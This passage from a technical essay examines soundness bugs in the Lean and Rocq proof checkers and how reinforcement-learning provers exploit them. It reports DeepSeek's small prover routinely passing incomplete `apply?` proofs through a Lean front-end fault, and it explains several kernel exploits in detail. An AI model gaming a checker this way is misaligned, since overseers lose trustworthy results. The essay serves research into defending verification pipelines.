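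In practice, p varies widely. If a model never writes the construct that a bug requires, p is zero and more searching won't help. Many of a model's attempts may also be near copies of one another, so a million attempts can amount to far fewer independent ones.

Reinforcement learning can raise p. The method that Ren and colleagues used compares the 32 candidates for a problem with one another and scores each by how much it beats the group. In the usual form of this method, the push toward an accepted proof is √((1 − m)/m), where m is the accepted share of the group. The push is 1 when half the group passes, and √31, or about 5.6, when only one of the 32 does. An exploit that succeeds on a problem the model otherwise fails therefore gets a very strong push, which makes it more likely to appear in the next round of candidates. Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that the model could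 already sometimes solve, which excludes problems the model has no hope of solving, unless the earlier solutions were also exploits.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and `apply?`

In April 2025 Ren and colleagues reported PutnamBench results for two versions of their model. The larger, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 problems. The smaller, with 7 billion, solved 13 problems that the larger one had not, using a mode that skips written reasoning. They presented this as skill discovery by reinforcement learning. The smaller model often used two Mathlib lemmas about cardinal numbers, and they suggested that this technique let it handle problems about finite sizes.

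One of the printed proofs is for problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition. It concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The task is to prove that if some a of the rows and b of the columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. The printed proof rewrites ab as the size of a cardinal number, states that this is at most the corresponding size for n, and converts back. The middle step is the entire theorem, and the proof supports it only with the word `apply?`.

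`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and suggests them to the user. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a proof-search tool, explains that a proof that still contains `apply?` is incomplete, just as if it contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns the user about `sorry` and records that the theorem depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that, in versions before 4.20.0, a fault in Lean's front end meant that a proof containing `apply?` could compile without the warning. A script that searched the source for the word `sorry` also found nothing.

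DeepSeek later revised the explanation in its report. According to the revised version, as relayed by Vamshi and Yang (2026) in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, the 7-billion-parameter model occasionally exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0's interface, and the lemmas about cardinals were part of the pattern that triggered it. *LeanTree* had suggested in July 2025 that the small model did better than the large one on such problems because only the small one had learned to use `apply?` this way.

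Vamshi and Yang then measured how often it happened. They ran DeepSeek's small model on PutnamBench in two ways. One sampled whole proofs, and the other used a tree search over plans in ordinary language, favoring plans whose proofs compiled. After each run, they used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Proofs that compiled | Depended on `sorryAx` | Left after the audit |
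|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of whole-proof attempts produced one more real solution and four more empty ones. The formula predicts this pattern when the easy problems run out and the exploit keeps working. The tree search found more of both kinds. Empty solutions made up between 31 and 44 per cent of the total in all four runs. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search method, and the counts are small, each coming from a single run.

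The same audit found no such proofs from two other models also trained with reinforcement learning, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek's model produced none that compiled on two physics benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* concludes that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Because the audit found such proofs from only one of the three models, it supports a weaker claim, that training can lead one model to use a loophole routinely while similarly trained models never use it.

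When someone asked for the axioms, Lean correctly reported the dependence on `sorryAx`, so the kernel was not at fault. The case shows how selection magnifies a fault in whatever decides the reward. It is only indirect evidence about kernel bugs, which may be much harder for a model to reach by writing tactics.

Other developers responded quickly. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user allows it. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean interface that allows the tactic but adds checks against false positives.

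### How should developers train provers?

The discovery prompted the Zulip thread in May 2025. GasStationManager argued that if a flawed proof checker supplies the reward, a model that explores enough will find the flaw and training will reinforce its use. Fixing each flaw afterwards would lead to a constant arms race, so developers should assume that the checker has bugs and design training to cope with them.

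One suggestion was to plant canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems. Since q is zero for a false statement, any accepted proof of one exposes a fault. A developer could also plant a statement together with its negation and see whether the model proves both. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about three million attempts on false statements for a 95 per cent chance of catching an exploit that succeeds once in a million tries.

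GasStationManager worried that developers who discard every model caught by a canary might get models that avoid the canaries but keep the exploit. Jason Rute, another participant, pointed out that a language model may not try to prove something obviously false. An exploit can also depend on the kind of goal. The proofs with `apply?` mostly involved cardinal numbers, so a canary about prime numbers might have caught nothing.

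Rute's main disagreement was about whether bugs are inevitable. He said DeepSeek's mistake was trusting Lean's front end too much. If a small amount of heavily inspected code decides whether a proof is accepted, there is little left to exploit. He proposed a checker that replays the proof in the kernel, lists its axioms and confirms that the theorem still matches the original statement. A faster version would be used for training and the strict one for published results. He expected these standards to mostly solve the problem unless a model found a true kernel bug. The Lean developers later released Comparator, which makes the checks he described.

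GasStationManager agreed that such a tool was necessary but doubted it would always be enough, because people who want to prove things about programs they will actually run have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. The larger complaint was that current training rewards a model for breaking the checker, but nobody gets a signal when this happens. Rute's checker lowers p, while canaries make it more likely that somebody notices when an exploit gets through.

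GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model, without access to Lean, judge whether each accepted proof makes sense, and later tested the idea. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both identified `apply?` as a gap in a DeepSeek proof from miniF2F. But another participant, Thomas Zhu, found that o3 had also reported errors that weren't there, and that Opus 4 had missed real ones, including a division that rounds down to a whole number in a step that requires a fraction. Both models also called DeepSeek's memory-intensive proof about numbers with three divisors invalid, although Lean accepts it, because they couldn't follow its chained tactics.

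The first of these proofs used `apply?` where it needed the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is true. The theorem was also true, so a search for false results would not have exposed the gap. Rute noted that nobody in the thread had seen the model's reasoning, and that the step may have looked legitimate in that reasoning.

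## Which kernel features do people avoid that a prover could reach?

DeepSeek's small model reached the `apply?` fault by writing ordinary tactics, because the fault was in Lean's front end. Most known kernel faults need more unusual input, which human authors have had little reason to produce. A prover could reach some of them with a line of ordinary source text, but others need a metaprogram or a hand-built file.

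### Equality tests in an unusual order

Definitional equality in Lean is not transitive. This does no harm as long as the kernel always returns the same result for the same check, but before August 2026 it sometimes didn't.

The cause was that the kernel cached successful comparisons as well as failed ones. It stored the successful ones in a union-find structure, which groups equal expressions and merges two groups when a member of one is found equal to a member of the other. After the kernel had accepted `a = b` and `b = c`, all three expressions were in one group, so it also accepted `a = c`, which it would have refused if that query had come first. The answer to a query therefore depended on the order of earlier queries, according to the notes for version 4.33.1, which describe the fix (#14806) (Lean, 2026).

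The extra acceptance was correct, because equality in Lean's underlying theory is transitive. The danger was that the same comparison could give "equal" at one moment and "not equal" at another while the kernel was building a single object. *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains how an exploit used this inconsistency. The test is part of Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many Lean checkers on a shared collection of test files.

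The exploit begins with three functions, A, B and C, that recurse on a proof that a number is accessible, meaning that no infinite descending chain starts from it. A and B contain different proofs of the same statement. Lean treats any two proofs of one statement as equal, so the kernel equates A and B, and after a few steps of computation it equates B and C for the same reason. But when the kernel compares A directly with C, the comparison fails because it involves a proof about 1 and a proof about 0, which prove different statements.

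The exploit also controlled when the kernel checked its groups. To save time, the kernel first compared two expressions' hashes, which are numbers computed from the expressions' contents, and skipped the groups if the hashes differed. Different expressions rarely share a hash by accident, but the exploit's constants and padding made the hashes match in one context and not in another, so the kernel equated expressions containing A and C only in the first context.

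The two contexts are two passes over the same inductive type. In one pass, the kernel works out what a user of the recursor must supply for each constructor, including an induction hypothesis for each argument of the type being defined. In the other, it writes the rule by which the recursor computes. The exploit's constructor has an argument whose type is an unevaluated expression that reduces to the type being defined only if A equals C. The comparison of A with C succeeds when the kernel works out what the user must supply, so the kernel requires a function of four arguments, one of them an induction hypothesis. The comparison fails when the kernel writes the rule, so the rule supplies only three. The next argument then takes the place of the induction hypothesis, and something declared as a proposition computes to `Bool`, the type whose members are true and false. Since all proofs of a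 proposition count as equal, true equals false, and a proof of `False` follows.

Authors normally write a constructor's argument type outright, as `Tree α` or `List (Tree α)`. They have no reason to make the kernel compute the type, let alone through a computation that depends on a hash collision. So it isn't surprising that the cache had caused no known trouble in human-written developments.

The official kernel accepted the test file in all four releases that the arena lists, from 4.28.0 to a nightly build of 1 August 2026. Replaying the file gave no protection, because the kernel rebuilt the same broken recursor. Nanoda and lean4lean reject the file, while rpylean and nyaya accept it. It is somewhat reassuring that lean4lean rejects the file, because lean4lean follows the official code closely. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation"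 and probably shares some bugs with the original.

Change #14806 replaced the groups with a plain cache that records only the pairs the kernel has compared. Change #14808 closes a wider gap. The kernel used to add the recursors it generated to the environment without checking them. It now checks each recursor's type and checks that each rule's result has the type the recursor declares. Checking only that the result has some type would not have caught the exploit, because a function still missing an argument is also well typed.

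### Data inside a proposition

A structure in Lean is a record with fields, and a projection reads one field out. Projections can be unsound when the structure is a proposition. A proof that some number is greater than 5 can consist of a number together with evidence that it is greater than 5. One proof may contain 6 and another 7, but Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If the kernel allowed a projection to read out the number, 6 would equal 7. So the kernel must reject projections that read data out of a proof.

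To enforce this, the kernel has to determine whether something is a proposition. It infers the candidate's type, computes as far as it can, and checks whether the result is `Prop`, the universe of propositions. The computation can get stuck, for example on a variable with no known value, and the result is then not a universe. Before change #14807, the kernel treated any result that wasn't visibly `Prop` as "not a proposition", so it let the data through when the computation got stuck. It now raises an error if the result is not a universe.

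According to Lean, the kernel's code for inductive types also contained its own copy of the faulty check, despite a comment that it should use the shared check. Change #14843 repaired the copy.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes an exploit that combines this fault with the cache. The exploit defines a family of types whose universe is a computation. When the hashes collide, the kernel accepts a member of the family as a proposition. Otherwise the computation is stuck, so the kernel doesn't recognize the member as a proposition and permits the projection. Nanoda rejects this file. But another version doesn't use the cache, and Lean's developers report that nanoda accepted a bogus proof based on #14807. They believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

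Nanoda's acceptance is the most worrying result among these bugs, because Nanoda is a separate implementation in another language. Both kernels seem to rely on the same natural assumption, that a type which isn't recognizably a proposition must be data. A second kernel protects much less against shared mistaken assumptions than against coding mistakes in the first.

A related bug concerned universe levels. People usually write `Prop` or `Type` and leave the rest to the front end. A level can also be an expression that simplifies to `Prop`, and the kernel didn't recognize all such expressions. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) class this as a soundness bug that also affected users of Comparator, and #14613 fixed it.

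### Numbers too large or too strange

A prover can easily reach the kernel's arithmetic because ordinary source text contains arithmetic. In January 2021, while Lean 4 was in early development, users found that the kernel's fast arithmetic disagreed with Lean's definition of the remainder. Every function in Lean must return something, so the definition gives 1 as the remainder when 1 is divided by 0, but the kernel's compiled routine returned 0. This allowed a one-line proof of `False`, for which Lean listed no axioms. Mathematicians seldom divide by zero, but a program that tries edge cases would soon try it.

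The kernel's fast routines rely on GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic, so a bug in GMP can become a soundness bug in Lean. Since version 4.33.1, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer because earlier versions can give incorrect results in corner cases. The official portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2, from an old set of packages chosen for portability. Checkers that don't use GMP would catch such an error. Nanoda, for example, uses an arithmetic library written entirely in Rust.

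A short expression can also produce an enormous number. The value of `2 ^ (10 ^ 10)`, for example, takes up more than a gigabyte. Change #14849 makes the kernel refuse numerals larger than 128 MB, which is enough for more than 300 million decimal digits. One reason the developers give is that the limit keeps arithmetic within the range where the library "is well exercised". The kernel therefore avoids some untested inputs by refusing them. Users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

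A numeral can also be malformed. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) used Lean's unsafe features to relabel a negative integer as a natural number, then a metaprogram to pass it to the kernel as a numeral. The kernel's fast comparison returned false both when checking whether it was at most 2⁶³ − 1 and when checking whether it was greater. One of these must be true of any natural number, so Hanson derived a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean reported that the proof depended on only one axiom, a standard one.

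The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a reference statement. Both read Lean's compiled files, which preserve the malformed object. Comparator first writes the proof out as text, which turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer passed.

Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the problem wasn't specific to natural numbers. Loading a compiled file places its contents straight into the program's memory, so a crafted file could probably confuse the kernel in other ways, such as by giving an expression a false hash. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user and suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel. GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's approach is safer but said the example still felt like a bug, since a kernel that handles numbers natively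 should do so robustly. Within hours, GasStationManager also fixed SafeVerify, which had been checking for unsafe definitions only after a step that discarded them.

The two views lead to different estimates of the risk from a prover. If a language model writes only tactic proofs, Böving's assumption holds and the model cannot produce the malformed numeral. If the model can run metaprograms and is trained on whatever the checker accepts, nothing in its training makes it act like a well-meaning user.

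### Sizes and names nobody writes

Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, and if it overflowed, the runtime could free an object that was still in use. Other data could then occupy the same memory, and the kernel would read it as if it were the original object. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, this could lead to a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, which is about the space that two billion eight-byte references take up. No mathematical argument needs that many references to one object, but a loop can create them.

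Change #14838 stops counting when the counter reaches its limit and never frees the object, an approach borrowed from the research language Koka. The fault didn't affect kernels that run without Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, but lean4lean is written in Lean and isn't exempt. So a checker can have entirely different logic from the official kernel and still depend on the same memory management.

*log who watches the watchers* describes another overflow in the runtime, outside the kernel. To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserves `24 + n`. If `n` is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps around to a small number, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then tries to read `n` bytes into them. A small file can trigger this if it lists an enormous size, as in the post's example of a crafted 156-byte ZIP file. People who test a program with files they already have would hardly ever see this.

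Monniaux and Boulmé thought Rocq's bug with large inductive types would be hard to exploit by accident. Rocq's virtual machine told the constructors of a type apart by labels, and once a type had more than about 255 constructors, two could get the same label. The machine then treated them as equal, although Rocq's logic can prove that different constructors are different. The bug arrived with the virtual machine in version 8.1, and Rocq's developers fixed it in 2015. It didn't affect coqchk.

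Most mathematical types are far smaller than this, but a program that formalizes a processor's instruction set, or encodes a long case analysis as a type with one constructor per case, could pass 255 without doing anything unusual. Coq's bug list also includes a buffer overflow on large expressions that can't be computed any further. It lasted from version 8.1 to 8.12.1 and was rated medium risk. Another, on very large records and functions, was still open in the list's 2024 edition.

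Names can cause similar trouble. When Lean's kernel rewrites a nested inductive type as a group of ordinary ones, it gives the new types names that contain `_nested`. A user's declaration could clash with one of these names, which caused a soundness bug until #14616 banned such names. Rocq's native-code evaluator had a comparable problem in its first releases. It translated Rocq names into OCaml names and turned the Greek letter `α` into `__U03b1_`. If a development also contained something called `__U03b1_`, the evaluator couldn't distinguish the two, which was enough to identify `True` with `False`. People are unlikely to pick such a name for a variable, but programs that generate code often do.

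### Recursion and modules in Rocq

In 2026 another gap came to light in Rocq's guard condition, involving a group of functions that call one another inside another recursive function. Suppose an outer function `f` receives `n` and passes a smaller part of it, `m`, to an inner function `g`, and that `g` and `h` call each other. If they always pass `m` along unchanged, `m` stays smaller than `n`, so `g` may safely call `f` on it. Rocq calls such an unchanged parameter uniform, and the guard check still uses the size information established for it outside the group.

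The kernel decided which parameters were uniform by looking only at each function's calls to itself. According to *CVE-2026-72703 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it therefore treated every parameter as uniform when no function in the group called itself. If `g` called only `h` and `h` called only `g`, the kernel examined no calls. One of them could then pass on a larger value than it received, and the kernel would still treat that value as smaller than `n`. The recursive call to `f` passed the guard even though the recursion might never end. One can use such a function to build a number that equals its own successor, and then to prove `False`.

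The proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` lists no assumptions for it. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* rates the severity as medium and lists all versions from 8.20 until the fix in 9.2.0 as affected. Neither advisory mentions coqchk.

Each part of such a definition is common. For example, functions on trees often come in pairs that call each other, one for a tree and one for a list of trees. But people rarely combine these parts, because an honest author who passes a growing value to a recursive function would expect it to loop. Evaluating the definition may also hang, which gives a person a clue and makes a prover's attempt time out. However, the guard condition rejects many functions that do terminate, and Rocq users are used to rephrasing a definition until it passes. A prover can do the same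 thousands of times, and if it finds a form that the guard wrongly accepts, it can't distinguish this from success.

Many people avoid Rocq's module system. A module that takes another module as a parameter is called a functor, and applying it makes the kernel copy declarations into a new context and adjust them. Several bugs occurred because the kernel left out an adjustment. Up to version 8.8.0, the kernel could replace a functor's parameter with its definition but drop the universe levels that belonged in it. The developers rated the risk as medium and weren't sure whether coqchk had the same fault. In versions 8.3 and 8.4, the kernel lost universe constraints when a user refined an interface with a `with` clause. The kernel also made an error when comparing interfaces whose universe levels are expressions such as `u + 1`. That bug lasted until 8.8.0 and was also present in coqchk.

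A prover working on a single theorem has even less reason than a person to write a functor. Program verification is different because Rocq's standard library supplies finite sets and maps as functors, so a development that uses them instantiates modules from the start. The prover's developers might then rely on experience with single theorems that never exercised the kernel's module code.

### Fast evaluators and compiled code

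Rocq users call the fast evaluators with the tactics `vm_compute`, which translates a term to bytecode, and `native_compute`, which translates it to OCaml and compiles it. They usually use them for proofs about concrete data, such as a check over thousands of cases. A normal program has values for all its inputs, but a term in a proof may contain variables with no value, so the evaluators must handle unfinished computations as if they were results. Many of the bugs in these evaluators involved unfinished computations. In version 8.9.0, for instance, `native_compute` gave wrong results when it read a field from a record whose value wasn't yet known.

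The evaluators also rely on receiving correctly typed terms. Some unsafe tactics can pass them an ill-typed term, which may corrupt memory. Rocq's developers still listed this bug as open in 2024. They think it could happen by chance, but would probably only cause a crash unless someone exploited it deliberately.

From version 8.13 to 8.16.0, a bug in Rocq's built-in arrays affected all three evaluators, including the ordinary one, as well as coqchk. In Rocq, updating an array produces a new one and leaves the old one as it was. To save memory, the implementation actually overwrites the old array and records how to undo the change. The kernel's comparison could skip the undo step and compare the changed contents instead of the original ones. Exploiting the bug requires only primitive arrays, which suit a program that translates imperative code into Rocq.

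Isabelle's `normalization` method also translates terms into programs, here in ML, runs them, and accepts the result without using the inference rules. Isabelle marks every theorem that depends on this as relying on an oracle, its term for outside code that may assert results. A reader could look for this mark to find theorems that a fault in the method might affect.

Lean's counterpart is `native_decide`. In *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a disagreement between Lean's logical definition and its compiled code for the function that extracts part of a string. When someone asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. An ordinary proof could therefore show that the extracted part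 was empty while `native_decide` showed that it wasn't, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Trail of Bits stresses that this isn't a kernel bug, and Lean still lists the extra axiom for compiled code. No real string comes near the position that triggers the fault, which explains why the error lasted so long in a function that many programs call.

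Lean hasn't always listed the extra axiom. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, wrote a function that reads a random byte and returns whether it is at least 128. He ran it twice using a built-in kernel operation that executed compiled code directly, without going through `native_decide`. One run could return false and the other true, so about one attempt in four produced a proof of `False` with no axioms listed. Carneiro suggested making the operation an axiom so that it would be listed. A person whose proof failed three times out of four would probably suspect it, but a search program would keep the attempt that succeeded.

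### What the prover has to be able to write

The release notes for the 2026 fixes also indicate how an attacker has to deliver each fault. Lean lists five definite soundness bugs among the kernel fixes in version 4.33.0. Three don't affect people who check proofs with Comparator, because the faulty objects don't survive the conversion to text. The objects do survive for the other two, which are the bug with universe levels and the one in nested inductive types with unused parameters, which Lean (2026) had first fixed in version 4.32.2.

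#14498, one of the three that don't survive, shows the difference. When the kernel works inside a function, it temporarily replaces the function's variable with a placeholder called a free variable. A finished declaration must not contain any free variables. The kernel checked this for definitions and theorems but mistakenly omitted the check for opaque declarations, whose values it doesn't unfold. Lean (2026) says in the notes for version 4.32.1 that only a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's own process could use the gap, and that such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

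Other faults require a file that Lean would never write. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* is a 106-line export file that falsely labels the recursor for the natural numbers as eligible for a shortcut meant for propositions with a single trivial proof. A checker that recomputes the label rejects the file, but one that uses the label unchecked can derive a contradiction. Rocq and its checker coqchk share a similar open weakness in their records of which names are aliases of one another. Exploiting it takes a plugin or a hand-built compiled file.

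Ordinary source text can still lead to invalid proofs reaching the kernel. Lean's release notes for versions 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 both describe faults in the automated tactic `grind` that made it produce proofs the kernel rejected. A person or a prover could therefore submit an invalid declaration unknowingly, just by calling `grind`. The kernel caught these proofs, but a tactic's mistake could produce an input that triggers a kernel bug as easily as a deliberate construction could, and a prover that calls automation more often than people do creates more chances for this to happen.

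The table groups the features by whether ordinary source text can reach them. Its classification of #14806, #14807 and #14838 relies on the Lean developers' statement that these need deliberately constructed input.

| Feature | Is ordinary source text enough? | Did another checker share the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by zero (Lean, 2021) | Yes | Not known |
| Arithmetic on large numbers with an old GMP (Lean) | Yes | Only checkers that use GMP |
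| Nested mutual recursion (Rocq) | Yes | Not known for coqchk |
| Interfaces with levels such as `u + 1` (Rocq modules) | Yes | coqchk did |
| Updated built-in arrays (Rocq) | Yes | coqchk did |
| Types with more than about 255 constructors (Rocq's `vm_compute`) | Yes | coqchk did not |
| Names that collide in translation (Rocq's `native_compute`) | Yes | coqchk did not |
| String slices at huge positions (Lean's `native_decide`) | Yes, with an extra axiom | Not a kernel fault |
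| Equality tests in an unusual order (Lean #14806) | No, a constructed declaration | rpylean and nyaya did; nanoda and lean4lean did not |
| Data projected out of a proposition (Lean #14807) | No, a constructed declaration | nanoda did; lean4lean probably did not |
| Reference-count overflow (Lean #14838) | No, constructed input and 18 GB of memory | nanoda did not |
| Malformed numeral (Lean) | No, a metaprogram | lean4checker did, since it runs the same kernel |
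| Free variable in an opaque value (Lean #14498) | No, a metaprogram in the kernel's process | Export to Comparator blocks it |
| Reserved `_nested` names (Lean #14616) | No, a metaprogram | Export to Comparator blocks it |
| False label on a recursor (Lean) | No, a hand-built export file | Only checkers that trust the label |
| Wrong alias records (Rocq) | No, a plugin or a hand-built file | coqchk does |

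## What have AI systems found, and would a prover find it unprompted?

AI systems helped find several of these faults in 2026, including some that ordinary source text cannot trigger. In almost every case, someone had asked for a bug or pointed the system at the checker's code. These finds are good evidence of what current systems can build when people want to break a checker, but weaker evidence of what a prover sends to the kernel when it is trying to prove a theorem.

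### Seven proofs of `False` in three days

Stérin tested Claude Opus 4.6 on existing Rocq lemmas in February 2026, and in March had the same model look for bugs in proof checkers by trying to prove `False`. It worked for about 72 hours, with tips from experts, and produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Rocq's developers had recorded 55 critical bugs over about two decades. If each of the seven proofs used a different bug, one model added about an eighth as many in three days.

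The result doesn't rank the systems, because Stérin warned that his tips for Rocq were better than the others. Despite the zero for Lean, its official kernel contained a soundness bug throughout the hunt, which the model missed. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the bug, which came to light in July. An unsuccessful hunt shows only that the model couldn't easily find a fault with those tips.

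The model found a proof of `False` in lean4lean but found nothing in the official code, which lean4lean follows closely. The translation therefore probably introduced the fault.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The bug of July 2026 became known through the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a repository with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof contained no `sorry`, Lean listed no axioms for it, and nanoda accepted it too.

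Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and opened issue #14576. The fault lay in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, and a small invented example shows where:

```lean
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 7 → Tree
```

`Tagged` has two parameters, a type and a number, but its constructor stores only a member of the type. Lean's developers call the number a phantom parameter because no constructor field mentions it. `Tree` is nested inside `Tagged`, so the kernel replaces `Tagged Tree 7` with an auxiliary type whose constructor stores a `Tree`. The 7 does not appear in the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked that it was a number.

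A metaprogram could therefore put a meaningless expression in place of the 7. The front end checks these arguments, so nobody could do this by writing an ordinary inductive type. According to the postmortem excerpts skybrian posted, the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

The exploit put a malformed projection in the unchecked position. In the kernel's language, a projection consists of a structure's name, a field's position, and the value to read the field from. The exploit named one structure but supplied a value of an unrelated type. Rapid7, a security company that catalogs vulnerabilities, describes the result as a type confusion, where the kernel treats a value as having a type it doesn't have. The kernel then accepts a proof of `False`. The published demonstration also pads two expressions until their hashes collide, which defeats the kernel's caching. Rapid7 treats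 the collision as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause.

### Two bugs in one proof

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug it didn't verify the structure name in a projection. It therefore wrongly accepted the malformed projection that Lean never inspected. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the original.

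Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed around 21 July, about a week before Gopinathan's report. The version that accepted Kumar's proof was about a week old, so an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the proof on the day he published it. Lean's developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two separate bugs, but that users need to keep both kernels up to date.

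This is true, but a proof that hits bugs in two separate programs is rare only if nothing favors it. The Lean bug made such a proof unusually easy to build, because the kernel skipped the expression altogether and whoever built the exploit could choose any expression that suited the other checker. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 warn that a proof can combine this bug with an unrelated bug in an external checker, and that the bug can be exploited against people who use Comparator.

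How the two bugs came together is still unknown. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. The case would be weaker evidence of the model's ability if it had read the report, because it then needed to find only one new bug and fit a known one to it. Otherwise, it found two bugs in two programs written in different languages and built a single expression that exploited both.

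Accounts also differ on who found the Lean bug. The Lean project credits Kumar with finding it and Gopinathan with reporting it, while Brossard credits Gopinathan with both. If Kumar knew about the bug before he published, the "disproof" was a demonstration rather than a case of a model cheating on a task set in good faith. One formal methods researcher has since described the "disproof" as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a formally verified proof checker that he co-wrote.

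Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained it, but Lean's own date for version 4.32.2 is 28 July. Brossard also proved `0 = 1` in version 4.31.0, with the strictest kernel setting and no axioms. The kernel accepted the compiled file again when he replayed it. He compared the risk to a software supply chain attack, since a project that imports a malicious package could inherit its false theorems.

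The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* says the case is no reason to gloat, since soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### More bugs in Lean and Rocq

Earlier that summer, before the Collatz bug, Patrick Hulin had found another bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean was missing a check for free variables in opaque declarations, which version 4.32.1 added on 22 July.

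Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the next three using the company's internal models: the order-dependent equality cache, the projection of data out of a proposition, and the overflowing reference count. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe this work as adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to break the system. According to the notes, an OpenAI agent also produced two different exploits of the cache fault after somebody had described it. Nanoda rejects both exploits.

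Trail of Bits came across the string-slicing fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review procedure, not while searching for a proof of `False`.

| Fault | Release with the fix | Who found it | What the AI system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variable in an opaque value | Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol helped him find it |
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, according to Lean | Helped produce the Collatz "disproof" |
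| Equality cache, projection, reference count | Lean 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI | Adversarial testing with internal models |
| String slices (not in the kernel) | Lean 4.34.0 | Trail of Bits | GPT-5.6 reviewed code |
| Recursive function passed as an argument | Rocq 9.2.0 | Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard | The advisory names no AI system |

The Rocq fault in the last row is another gap in the guard condition. If a recursive function `f` passes itself to another function `g`, and `g` applies it to a value that isn't a smaller part of `f`'s input, the recursion may never end. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, the guard check catches this if `g` is an ordinary definition, because it unfolds the definition and finds the call, but it didn't follow the call if `g` was itself recursive. The advisory credits Stérin, which suggests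 this may be one of the seven proofs from his March hunt, but it doesn't confirm that.

Red Hat (2026) entered the fault in nested mutual recursion in its bug tracker on 24 August, and the report on self-passing functions followed that evening. The fix was slow to reach some users. Red Hat's ticket for the Linux distribution Fedora, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), closed only on 6 October, with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

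Two other Rocq faults had no released fix when the advisories appeared in August. VulnCheck describes one in which a recursive function rewrites its argument along an equality between two types. The rewriting preserves the inductive type but corrupts the kernel's record of which parts of the argument are smaller. A second function that calls the first inherits this record, and the kernel then accepts recursion that never ends, which leads to a contradiction. The demonstration assumes two axioms that follow from univalence, the principle that equivalent types are equal. These axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard check, the kernel's test that recursion ends. Rocq's developers had proposed a fix but hadn't merged it.

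The other fault involves universes. *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, reports that Rocq can stop enforcing a constraint between two universe levels, which lets a known paradox produce a proof of `False`. The proof needs no plugin or axiom, and `Print Assumptions` lists nothing suspicious once the module containing the trick has closed.

On 3 December, Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that few soundness bugs had come to light in the years before 2026, and that AI models had since become very good at finding them. He looked back at "a short spike of bugs" in the Lean kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He gave no counts, so it is hard to know how much of the decline after the spike came from there being fewer bugs left to find and how much from less searching.

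### What compiler bugs suggest

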